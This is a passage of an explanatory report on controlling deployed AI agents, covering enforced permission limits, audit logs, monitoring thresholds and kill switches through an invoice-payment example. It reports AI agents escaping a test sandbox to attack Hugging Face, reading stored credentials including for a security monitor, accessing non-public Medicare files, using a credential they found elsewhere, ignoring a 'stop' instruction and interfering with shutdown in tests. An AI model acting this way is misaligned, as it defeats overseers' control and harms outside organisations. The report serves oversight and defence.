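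Finally, someone has to check that forbidden actions fail. IMDA advises deployers to attempt them before launch. The tester should ask the agent to make the forbidden request and also send it directly to the payment software. If the agent declines by itself, the request never reaches the limit, so the tester doesn't learn whether the limit works.

The invoice agent's controls should block a payment of $5,001, a payment to an unlisted supplier, an edit to a bank record and any request with an expired credential. They should allow a payment of exactly $5,000 to a listed supplier. The tester should also send two payments at the same time, because software that checks the hourly total before recording either one may let both through.

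City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had a consultancy run a comparable test of data access. The testers logged in to the company's internal agent with restricted accounts, asked about subjects outside those accounts' permissions, and compared the answers with those authorised users received.

### The invoice agent's rules

The version of the agent that pays suppliers itself could have these rules:

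1. Pay only suppliers on the approved list, and only to the account on record.
2. Never add a supplier or change bank details.
3. Never pay more than $5,000 in one payment.
4. Never pay more than $20,000 in any one hour.

A payment that breaks the first, third or fourth rule goes to a clerk. The software refuses any request to edit supplier records, because the agent never needs to make one. The payment system, not the agent, keeps the running total.

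| Case | Result under the four rules |
|---|---|
| A $900 invoice from an unknown company | Stopped by the supplier list |
| An email asks the agent to update a supplier's bank account | Stopped, because the agent can't edit records |
| The agent reads $1,840 as $18,400 | Stopped by the payment cap |
| The agent reads $480 as $4,800 | Paid |
| The agent pays the same $900 invoice forty times in an hour | 22 payments go through, then the hourly limit stops the rest |
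| An approved supplier bills $4,200 for work it never did | Paid |
| A genuine $7,500 invoice | Held for a clerk |

The rules are best at stopping large or unusual errors and do nothing about a small one that looks like normal business. The agent is supposed to match each invoice to an order, which should catch the $4,800 mistake, but that step relies on the same model that misread the number.

More rules would close some of these gaps. Conventional software can recheck the amount against the purchase order and refuse to pay an invoice number twice. It should also apply the cap to the whole invoice, since an agent could otherwise pay a $12,000 bill in three parts of $4,000. The company still needs its daily ceiling, because the hourly limit alone would allow $160,000 in an eight-hour day.

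The false $4,200 invoice is harder to stop. If it came from an outsider posing as the supplier, the first rule would send the money to the real supplier, who could return it. But if the supplier is dishonest and an order exists, every detail is correct except that nobody did the work. A rule requiring a delivery record would help, unless an employee had signed for a delivery that never happened. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge more generally that access control can't prevent misuse within the permissions granted. To catch the false invoice, the company needs someone who knows whether the work took place.

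### Three systems that enforce limits

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy made up of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent.

Writing a separate policy for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the model then proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to messages sent to that name.

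A model that drafts rules can draft bad ones, particularly after reading an email that contains planted instructions. A separate program therefore compares each new policy with the old one by formal logic. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval if it would allow any call that the old policy didn't. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

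Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that agents did their legitimate tasks about as well as before, with marginal losses for some models. They had set Progent to approve every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% is evidence for the drafted rules, not for the approval step. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it, no attacks succeeded.

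Both benchmarks consist of deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how often Progent would stop an honest mistake such as a duplicate payment. *Progent* reports that most failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write. It also warns that updates may loosen the limits when the agent reads hostile text. The comparison program addresses this only if whoever approves the added permissions considers them.

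*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes its limits from OAuth, a widely used system that gives one application restricted access to a user's account in another. OAuth divides access into scopes, such as reading email or managing a calendar, and MiniScope ranks these by how many actions each one covers. For each request, it calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to grant any that are missing, much as a phone does for an app. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards only permitted calls.

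For comparison, Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions, and commercial models found the minimum 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–7% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions at a rate of 18–60%, depending on the type of user, so they would still see many prompts. The requests were synthetic, though the ten applications were real.

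More than one set of permissions may count as the smallest. The invoice agent might check a supplier by reading either the supplier database or past correspondence, and neither kind of access includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that *MiniScope* doesn't discuss whether its answer is the only one. Someone at the company would have to decide which access is less dangerous.

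MiniScope is also coarser than Progent. It doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission that the user has already granted, so an agent allowed to send email can send it to the wrong person. For payments, MiniScope would not enforce the rules on suppliers and amounts, which Progent can express as conditions on a call. An hourly limit also requires a component that keeps a running total across calls.

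AgentBound limits what an agent's tools can access. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the programs that provide those tools, called MCP servers, often run with all the access the agent has on the computer. AgentBound gives each server a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, modelled on Android app permissions, and blocks access to everything else.

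Bühler and colleagues generated these lists automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. The developers who replied said 80.9% were correct as they stood, so a deployer would have to find and correct about one in five. Enforcement added a trivial delay, averaging 0.6 milliseconds. AgentBound would protect the invoice agent's computer from a faulty mailbox tool, but it couldn't detect a bad payment.

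### Letting a model sort the tools

Enforcing a rule such as "never delete anything" requires someone to identify which tools delete things. Yan tested whether a language model could do this from each tool's name, description and input format. Three people labelled the actions of 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model got the main action right for 90% of those tools, but its full set of action labels matched the human labels for only 69%.

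Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. At that rate, if a company had 50 tools that could delete records, an agent forbidden to delete anything could still use about seven of them.

Sending the model's low-confidence answers to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions to 7%, and it couldn't catch errors that the model made confidently. The model also classified difficult tools inconsistently. When it classified ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed.

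The sample was deliberately hard, so the error rates may be lower for ordinary tools. They could also be higher, since Yan didn't test misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Even when software enforces a rule perfectly, wrong labels can lead to the wrong result.

A person can label the invoice agent's four or five tools in an afternoon. A classifier is more useful for an agent with hundreds of tools, where it could draft the labels for a person to correct. The software can block a new tool until a person has checked it.

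### Blocked work, upkeep and workarounds

Every limit stops some legitimate work. The $7,500 invoice has to wait for a clerk, and the delay might cost the company an early-payment discount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system stops, but notes that the field has no agreed way to do so. A deployer can at least count how many blocked actions a person later approves. If clerks approve nearly all the payments between $5,000 and $8,000 after a proper check, the cap may be too low.

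Limits also need updating because the company changes suppliers, prices rise, and a software update can give an existing tool a new function. Each change can leave a rule too tight or too loose. Loose rules are more dangerous because nobody complains about them. IMDA adds that most authorisation systems use fixed permissions, while an agent may need different ones for each task. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security.

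People may also turn the limits off, as most Claude Code users have done at some point with at least some of its permission prompts. Those prompts interrupted the user, and there is less evidence on how often people remove limits that work silently. In either case, the precaution is to give control of the limit to someone other than the person it inconveniences. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that take priority over task-specific ones, so a user can't override them by approving a new permission. At the company, the finance director could control the payment cap, with a second person confirming any increase.

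Limits on an agent can backfire if they are too strict. A clerk who can't get an urgent invoice through the agent may give it a colleague's login or use another tool. The work would then happen outside the boundary, and the company wouldn't have a good record of it. A quick way to request an exception makes this less likely.

### Tightening boundaries with the tier

ARC first lists behavioural boundaries at Tier 2, but a few basic ones are easy enough to apply to every agent. Even a low-risk agent that only searches documents should have its own identity and no permission to edit them. Instructions are enough for its other limits, such as which topics to avoid, if breaking them would cause little harm and the harm would be easy to fix.

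At the medium tier, the deployer should take every limit that protects money, records or outsiders out of the agent's instructions and enforce it in software. The version of the invoice agent that only prepares payments has no credential for releasing them, so a spending cap matters less. A limit on the number of prepared payments would still keep the clerk from facing hundreds at once.

A high-tier agent needs limits on the details and total effect of its actions because it can complete them alone. For the version that pays suppliers, these limits are the four rules, the checks against orders and earlier payments, credentials that expire after each batch, and a network connection that reaches only the mailbox and the accounting system. The company should repeat the tests of forbidden actions whenever it changes a tool or a limit.

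A high-risk agent can also start with tighter limits than it will eventually need. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, kept them to lower-risk systems and barred them from connecting to MCP servers. The company could similarly launch its agent with a $500 cap and ten suppliers, then raise the cap once clerks have checked a few hundred payments. Raising the cap increases the harm the agent can do, so the company should rescore the agent before each increase.

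## Keeping logs and monitoring a running agent

The invoice agent's payment rules would let it pay $4,800 for a $480 invoice. Monitoring could catch this mistake before the evening payment run. If it doesn't, an audit log lets someone trace it afterwards.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses logging and monitoring as ways to learn who uses agents, and where, how and why they use them. It also assesses agent identifiers, which show other parties that they are dealing with an agent and can show which one.

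### What a log entry should hold

A log entry should let someone who wasn't there work out what the agent did, on whose authority and with what information. An entry for the misread invoice could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 14 September, 15:42:07, entry 20,481 |
| Agent | Invoice agent, afternoon batch 3 |
| Acting for | Accounts department; the finance manager owns the agent |
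| Versions | Model release, instructions version 12, payment rules version 7 |
| Input | Invoice 7731 from supplier 208, with a link to the stored file |
| Tool calls and replies | Looked up order 5519, and the accounting system returned a total of $480; recorded the invoice amount as $4,800; reported a match; requested payment |
| Checks | Supplier on the list; amount below $5,000; hourly total now $9,300, below $20,000 |
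| Approval | None needed under version 7 of the rules |
| Result | Payment queued for the 18:00 bank run |

An investigator can quickly find the fault here. The accounting system returned the right total, but the agent misread the invoice and then reported that two different amounts matched. If the agent had written its own log entry, it might have put "matched order 5519, paid $4,800", which looks normal. The surrounding software should therefore record each tool call and reply as it happens, rather than store the agent's summary.

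If the misreadings began with a new model release, the company can use the version numbers to find every invoice that release handled and check for related mistakes. When an agent starts helper agents, the log also needs an entry for each helper, showing which agent started it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that both the deployer and the providers of an agent's tools keep logs. The deployer's log shows how a tool affected the agent, while the provider's log shows more about what the tool did. Comparing the two can also reveal gaps in logging. If the bank has a record of a supplier payment that doesn't appear in the agent's log, the payment went through a route the company isn't recording.

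### Tampering, retention and privacy

A log is weak evidence if the agent, or a clerk who made a mistake, can edit it. One protection is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a function that turns any text into a short code, called a fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the text changes. If somebody changes $4,800 to $480 in entry 20,481, the fingerprints of that entry and every entry after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should copy the latest one every evening to a system that neither the agent nor the accounts staff can change.

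The monitoring system needs the same separation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

How long to keep a log depends on how late a problem can surface. The EU's AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs should be kept long after the agent stops running, because its effects may appear later or a successor may continue its work. For example, a supplier might dispute one of the invoice agent's payments a year after it was made. The simplest policy is to keep payment entries for as long as the company keeps its other payment records.

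A deployer can't rely on the model's supplier to have a copy of the logs. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud providers offer access to language models without storing logs, though they still monitor requests for abuse as they come in. Google's version of this service kept logs for 72 hours.

The invoice agent's log will contain personal data. A self-employed supplier's invoice may show a home address and bank account, and approval records show how fast each clerk works. Chan and colleagues warn that once agents do many of a person's tasks, information about the agents is also information about the person, and that governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. They suggest limiting how many records each reader can see and how much detail those records include.

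Managers at the invoice company might see only monthly totals. A routine reviewer could see entries with supplier numbers instead of names, and an investigator could open the full record of one payment after giving a reason. If the log links to the invoice instead of copying it, the company can delete the invoice later without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent depends on the vendor for much of this information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* checked eight safety topics for each of 30 prominent agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 items. Information was missing most often for enterprise agents, the kind a company might buy to handle invoices (69 of 104 items, compared with 42 of 96 for chat agents).

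Ten of the 30 agents show their reasoning and a detailed trace of their actions, and another six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. For many enterprise agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

The researchers read documentation and tried some demonstrations, but didn't test how the agents behave. A blank may therefore mean only that the developer hasn't published anything about that feature. They invited every developer to correct the entries, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some products have probably changed since.

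An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety. The two editions chose agents by different criteria, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

The index also found that many agents are hard to recognise from outside. Only seven of the 30 publish stable details that a website can use to verify them, and six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. If an agent looks like a human visitor, the website's owner may struggle to trace a problem back to whoever runs the agent.

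Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask the vendor for a sample log entry and compare its fields with those in the invoice example. If the entry leaves out tool outputs, the buyer may have to record them in its own systems.

### Watching the agent while it runs

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, but that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring to be effective. A company can easily collect far more records than its staff will ever read.

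Monitoring doesn't require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message at once whether or not the app keeps a chat history. But monitoring must lead to action in time. If a clerk doesn't see an alert about the $4,800 payment until after the 6 p.m. bank run, the company has to ask the supplier for its money back.

According to Chan and colleagues, real-time monitoring works best for breaches of clear rules, because the system has to decide immediately. For the misread invoice, conventional software could compare the $4,800 with the $480 on the order and raise an alert within a second. Monitoring can also be used to detect unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in payments to one supplier.

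Some failures become visible only over many actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for a month and lost money. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A monitor that checked one sale at a time might have accepted each discount, but a weekly profit figure would have shown the loss. The invoice company could track monthly totals for each supplier and the share of payments just under the $5,000 cap.

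### Where to set the alert threshold

Anthropic's rates for auto mode can illustrate the trade-off between misses and false alarms in payments, though a payment monitor's real rates would differ. The sensitive setting is auto mode without its second look, and the strict setting includes it. Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a year, about 40 each working day, and 10 of the year's payments are wrong.

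| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Wrong payments caught, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms a year | 849 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 92 | about 1 in 6 |

The sensitive setting catches one more wrong payment a year but raises about 800 more false alarms. A clerk could handle that, since it is only three or four alerts a day. The greater problem is that a clerk who finds 91 false alarms for every real one may stop checking them properly. If the agent took 10,000 actions a day instead of a year, the sensitive setting would produce hundreds of false alarms daily, and the company would need the strict one.

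A deployer can also set two thresholds for suspicious payments. Mildly suspicious payments go on a list that a clerk checks before they are sent to the bank, and the most suspicious ones trigger an immediate alert to someone.

### Sampling and automated reviewers

To find the mistakes that alerts miss, someone has to read a random sample of the actions that raised no alert. But sampling is a poor way to catch rare mistakes. If 1% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one wrong payment, since 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 payments. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, as in the threshold example, it takes about 3,000.

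AI models can read far more records than people can. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model separates security signals that indicate real problems from everyday noise. After an attack in July, the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, also used models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company had to switch to a model running on its own computers. A deployer that plans to investigate incidents with a model should first test it on old incident records.

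Some automated monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable to monitor. A monitor for the invoice agent can compare amounts, suppliers and orders without relying on that reasoning.

### How long two incidents took to detect

OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. They had escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure give enough detail to measure the delays.

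| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders link it to a security test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the affected service offline, makes changes and resumes the tests on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, from Saturday to Monday. |
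| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a further alert. Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. It had received its first alert two weeks before the attack, and in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The monitoring had worked to some extent, but OpenAI didn't act on the signals strongly enough. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

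Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents got out by a different route in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. Independent reviewers therefore didn't examine the June decision, and the account of the June alert is OpenAI's own.

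Hugging Face also received signals that it didn't connect in time. Its automated system eventually flagged the attack, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, says that several security tools produced signals but nobody raised their priority. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

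The second incident went undetected for longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company therefore took between 10 and 40 days to report what it had found, a delay that faster detection would not have shortened.

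The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident doesn't measure how well monitoring works for agents in ordinary use. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release, and those incidents have the same limitation. The Medicare dates don't show whether that agent was being tested or in use, or whether anything was monitoring it.

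An accounts department is also unlikely to run an agent that looks for security flaws, but it could still repeat the mistake of 27 June, when people saw an alert, found an explanation for it and let the agent continue.

OpenAI has since reported that its current monitor, which examines models' reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the automated reviewer from its coding agent Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI ran both checks with hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate for either, so readers can't tell whether staff could keep up with the false alarms.

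### Who responds, and when

Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a severe alert on any day of the week. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, and it pages people at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

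OpenAI's time limits would be too long for the invoice agent late in the day. They allow thirty minutes to notify someone and another thirty to decide, so a wrong payment made at 5:15 could leave in the 6 p.m. bank run before anyone had to act. The company could move payments made after 5 p.m. to the next day's run. It could also have the software hold any flagged payment until a clerk clears it, which protects the money even if the clerk is away.

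The company needs to name a responder and a deputy, and give both the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager first. The cheapest way to have someone available is to run the agent only during office hours. If the company wants the agent to pay invoices overnight, it has to weigh the cost of an on-call employee against the savings.

The company should also time the response to alerts. Planting a false payment late on a Friday afternoon would show how long the alert takes to reach someone and how long that person takes to act. The company should record the two delays separately, because a faster monitor won't help if nobody answers the alert.

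### Monitoring by tier

| Tier | Example | Monitoring | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent that searches company policies | A monthly review of a sample of the log | The agent's owner, within a few days |
| Medium | The invoice agent that prepares payments | Alerts on mismatches, and a weekly review of the log and of payments the clerk refused | The clerk, before releasing the payment |
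| High | The invoice agent that pays suppliers itself | Automated checks on every payment, with continuous watching for unusual patterns | A named responder, on duty whenever the agent runs |

From tier to tier, a company should vary how closely it reads an agent's logs more than what it records in them. It can decide to read an old log more closely after an incident, but it can't recover details it never recorded. Chan and colleagues nevertheless suggest collecting more information where the risk is higher, because detailed logs cost more and intrude further on privacy. A reasonable compromise is to record tool calls, approvals and results for every agent, and to keep complete inputs only at the medium and high tiers.

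For the most consequential work, the monitoring rules for people are a useful minimum for agents doing the same work. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents trading in financial markets might need monitoring at least as strict as that for human traders. Similarly, if a company reviews every payment above a certain amount when a clerk makes it, it has little reason to review fewer when an agent does.

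Continuous monitoring may also be cost-effective. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked risk management for agents, which includes continuous monitoring, tenth in importance among AI security priorities but fourth in cost-effectiveness. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that develops monitoring tools for agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

If the company reviews logs only monthly, a low-risk agent can do a month's worth of damage before anyone looks. The company should therefore add one automatic alert even at the low tier, for any attempt to use a tool that the agent didn't have when the company assigned its tier. If the policy-search agent tries to send an email, for example, its owner should find out that day.

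## Building and testing a kill switch

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can stop the agent, and telling the agent to stop may not be enough. Yan describes an agent that was deleting a researcher's emails without her approval and kept going after she told it to stop.

A typed "stop" is just another instruction, and an agent partway through a list of actions may not read it until the list is finished. A kill switch acts on the software and accounts around the agent, so it works regardless of how the model responds to the request. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the switch where the agent can't access it.

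Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) included a kill switch in its interim advice on AI agents, published on 20 August 2026. The agency says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of the advice, adds that a named person should be in charge of agent activity.

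### What has to stop

Ending the invoice agent's program can leave a good deal of its work still running.

| What may continue | Example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The server restarts the program automatically, as it would after a crash | End the process, then disable automatic restarts and scheduled batches |
| Credentials and sessions | A login from 9 a.m. still works after someone changes the password | Revoke the credentials and close open sessions in every connected system |
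| Copies and sub-agents | A second copy, started for a busy afternoon, keeps paying | End everything that runs under the agent's identity or on its behalf |
| Queued work | Forty payments are waiting for the 6 p.m. bank run | Freeze the queue in the accounting software |
| Instructions already sent | The bank has a payment order, and a supplier has an email promising payment | Ask each recipient to cancel, and list what nobody can recall |

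The company should first block the payment tool and freeze the queue to keep the money in the account. It can then revoke the agent's access and end its processes. If a clerk ends the processes first, the queue may keep sending payments, and the company may lose the agent's working memory, which an investigator would want to see.

Changing an agent's password may not end its open sessions. Many systems check the password only at login and then issue an access token, a temporary pass that stays valid until it expires. If the token lasts an hour and a clerk changes the password at 5 p.m., the agent may be able to keep working until 6. The company can issue tokens that last five minutes, or have the payment software check with the login system at every request. According to Heaton, the NCSC also prefers short-lived credentials and counts every login session, access grant and software key the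 agent holds as part of its blast radius. The company can use an inventory of these as its list of what to revoke.

Heaton points out that if each agent has its own identity, staff can switch off one without affecting the others. If three agents share a login, revoking it stops all three, so whoever is on duty may hesitate to do it.

Revoking an agent's own credentials doesn't help if it is using someone else's. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes a case at PocketOS where an agent found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to access the live database. A company deploying an agent therefore also needs a way to cut the agent's network connection.

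Where to cut off an agent depends on how the company has connected it. Heaton lists four levels of network access from the NCSC's advice: unrestricted internet access, an approved list of destinations, access only to the AI model's own service, and no outside access. If the model runs on an outside service, blocking access to that service stops the agent from choosing new actions. With no outside access, the model runs inside the agent's isolated environment, so the company has to stop it there.

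Some effects continue in other organisations' systems after an agent is shut down. Heaton notes that fetching a web page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset, so even an agent that only reads may leave something to undo.

If the agent is stopped after the bank receives a payment but before the accounting software records it, the agent may pay the invoice again when it restarts. The check against paying an invoice number twice prevents this only if the software records the number before it sends the payment.

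### Milder responses and who may order them

Some problems call for less than a full shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill aimed at large AI developers, lists measures for regulators to consider: slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending the system or shutting it down. It also mentions moving the work to a backup or an earlier version. A deployer can use the same measures on a single agent.

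| Response | What happens to the invoice agent | When to use it | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | It makes at most one payment every ten minutes | Payments rise and nobody knows why | Monitoring software or any clerk |
| Disable one capability | It goes on matching invoices, but a clerk releases each payment | The errors affect only payments | Any clerk |
| Suspend | It stops, its records stay intact and the queue freezes | Several payments look wrong | Monitoring software or any clerk |
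| Shut down | It also loses all access, and staff end every copy | It has gone beyond its limits, or an outsider may control it | The named responder or the deputy |

Disabling the payment capability turns the high-risk version of the agent into the medium-risk one. The company can prepare for this by building both versions and keeping the clerk's release screen ready.

In its May 2026 guidance, which New Business reprints, the NCSC tells organisations that before they connect an agent to real systems or data, they should decide who can stop it. They should also know who owns it, approves its access, monitors it and reviews incidents.

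It makes sense to let more people stop the agent than restart it. A clerk who suspends it needlessly creates an hour or two of extra work for the company. If someone restarts the agent too early, it may repeat the fault, so the finance manager should approve a restart only after the company knows the cause.

While the agent is stopped, suppliers still need to be paid. The agent handles about 40 payments a day, and at ten minutes each, a clerk would need almost seven hours to make them by hand. The company could manage that for a few days by prioritizing the invoices due soonest, if a clerk still has the permissions and remembers the procedure. If the fault began with a new model release, going back to the earlier release may be quicker, but only if the model's provider still offers it.

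### What a slow stop costs

Suppose that the company has changed its system so that payments leave at once instead of waiting for the evening bank run. It has also removed the hourly limit. One afternoon the agent starts to pay invoices that it should have rejected, four a minute at $2,000 each:

loss = wrong payments per minute × amount of each × minutes until payments stop

The company loses $8,000 a minute. A clerk takes 15 minutes to notice, the manager takes 5 to decide, and revoking the agent's access takes 1. By then the payment software has accepted another 4 minutes' worth of payments, which it still sends. The losses last 25 minutes and total $200,000.

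| Change to the system | Minutes of wrong payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $200,000 |
| Revoke access instantly | 24 | $192,000 |
| Freeze the queue as well as revoking access | 21 | $168,000 |
| Decide in 1 minute instead of 5 | 21 | $168,000 |
| Notice in 3 minutes instead of 15 | 13 | $104,000 |
| All four changes | 4 | $32,000 |
| None of these, but a cap of $20,000 an hour | 2.5 | $20,000 |

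Revoking access instantly, which most people picture as a kill switch, saves only $8,000. Noticing the fault sooner saves twelve times as much. The spending cap saves more than all four changes combined and works even when nobody is awake, but it must apply to any 60-minute period. If it resets on the hour and the fault begins at 2:50, the agent can pay out $20,000 before 3:00 and another $20,000 just after.

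A cap slows the loss, but the company also needs a kill switch to end it. If nobody stops the agent, it can lose another $20,000 in the next hour, and the cap blocks genuine payments once mistaken ones have used it up.

This fault should be easy to notice, because at four payments a minute the agent would complete a normal day's work in ten minutes. An alert at the tenth payment in an hour would sound after two and a half minutes. If the software then suspended the agent and froze the queue without waiting for anyone, the loss would be $20,000, the same as under the cap. Throttling the agent to one payment every ten minutes would also give staff time to investigate, at a cost of $12,000 an hour.

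Keeping the evening bank run would be better still. If the fault began at 3 p.m., the company would have until 6 to notice it and freeze the queue without losing anything. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer for their money.

The five minutes for the decision are also worth questioning, because the manager could suspend the agent first and investigate afterwards. Suppose that a needless suspension costs $400 in clerks' time, while five minutes of thought during a real fault cost $40,000. If p is the probability that the alert is real, suspending first is cheaper when

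p × $40,000 > (1 − p) × $400

This holds whenever p is above about 1%, so the manager should suspend the agent even if the alert is probably false. The answer would be different for an agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases, because stopping abruptly could itself do serious harm. For that kind of agent, the deployer should work out in advance at which points it can stop safely.

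### Kill functions in automated trading

Financial firms had to stop fast-moving software long before AI agents were deployed. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, which the new orders set off by accident. The system made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

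Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. During the crisis, employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made matters worse because the old function then ran on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. A company that suspends its agent first can diagnose the fault without losing $10 million, or $8,000, a minute.

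Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order. The deployer of an AI agent similarly has to work out, among other things, how to cancel queued work and identify who or what is behind it.

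The US market access rule, which the SEC found Knight had violated, focuses on prevention. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. The credit and capital limits resemble the invoice agent's spending cap, and the sum above suggests why regulators would want them as well as a switch.

Trading is easier in one respect, because exchange orders have a standard form and a firm can cancel an unexecuted one with a standard message. An AI agent may have sent an email, changed a database and placed an order with a supplier, and each of these needs a different remedy, if one exists. Even in trading, a kill switch can stop only orders that haven't been executed, so it would not have recovered Knight's losses on trades already made.

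### Do kill switches suit AI agents?

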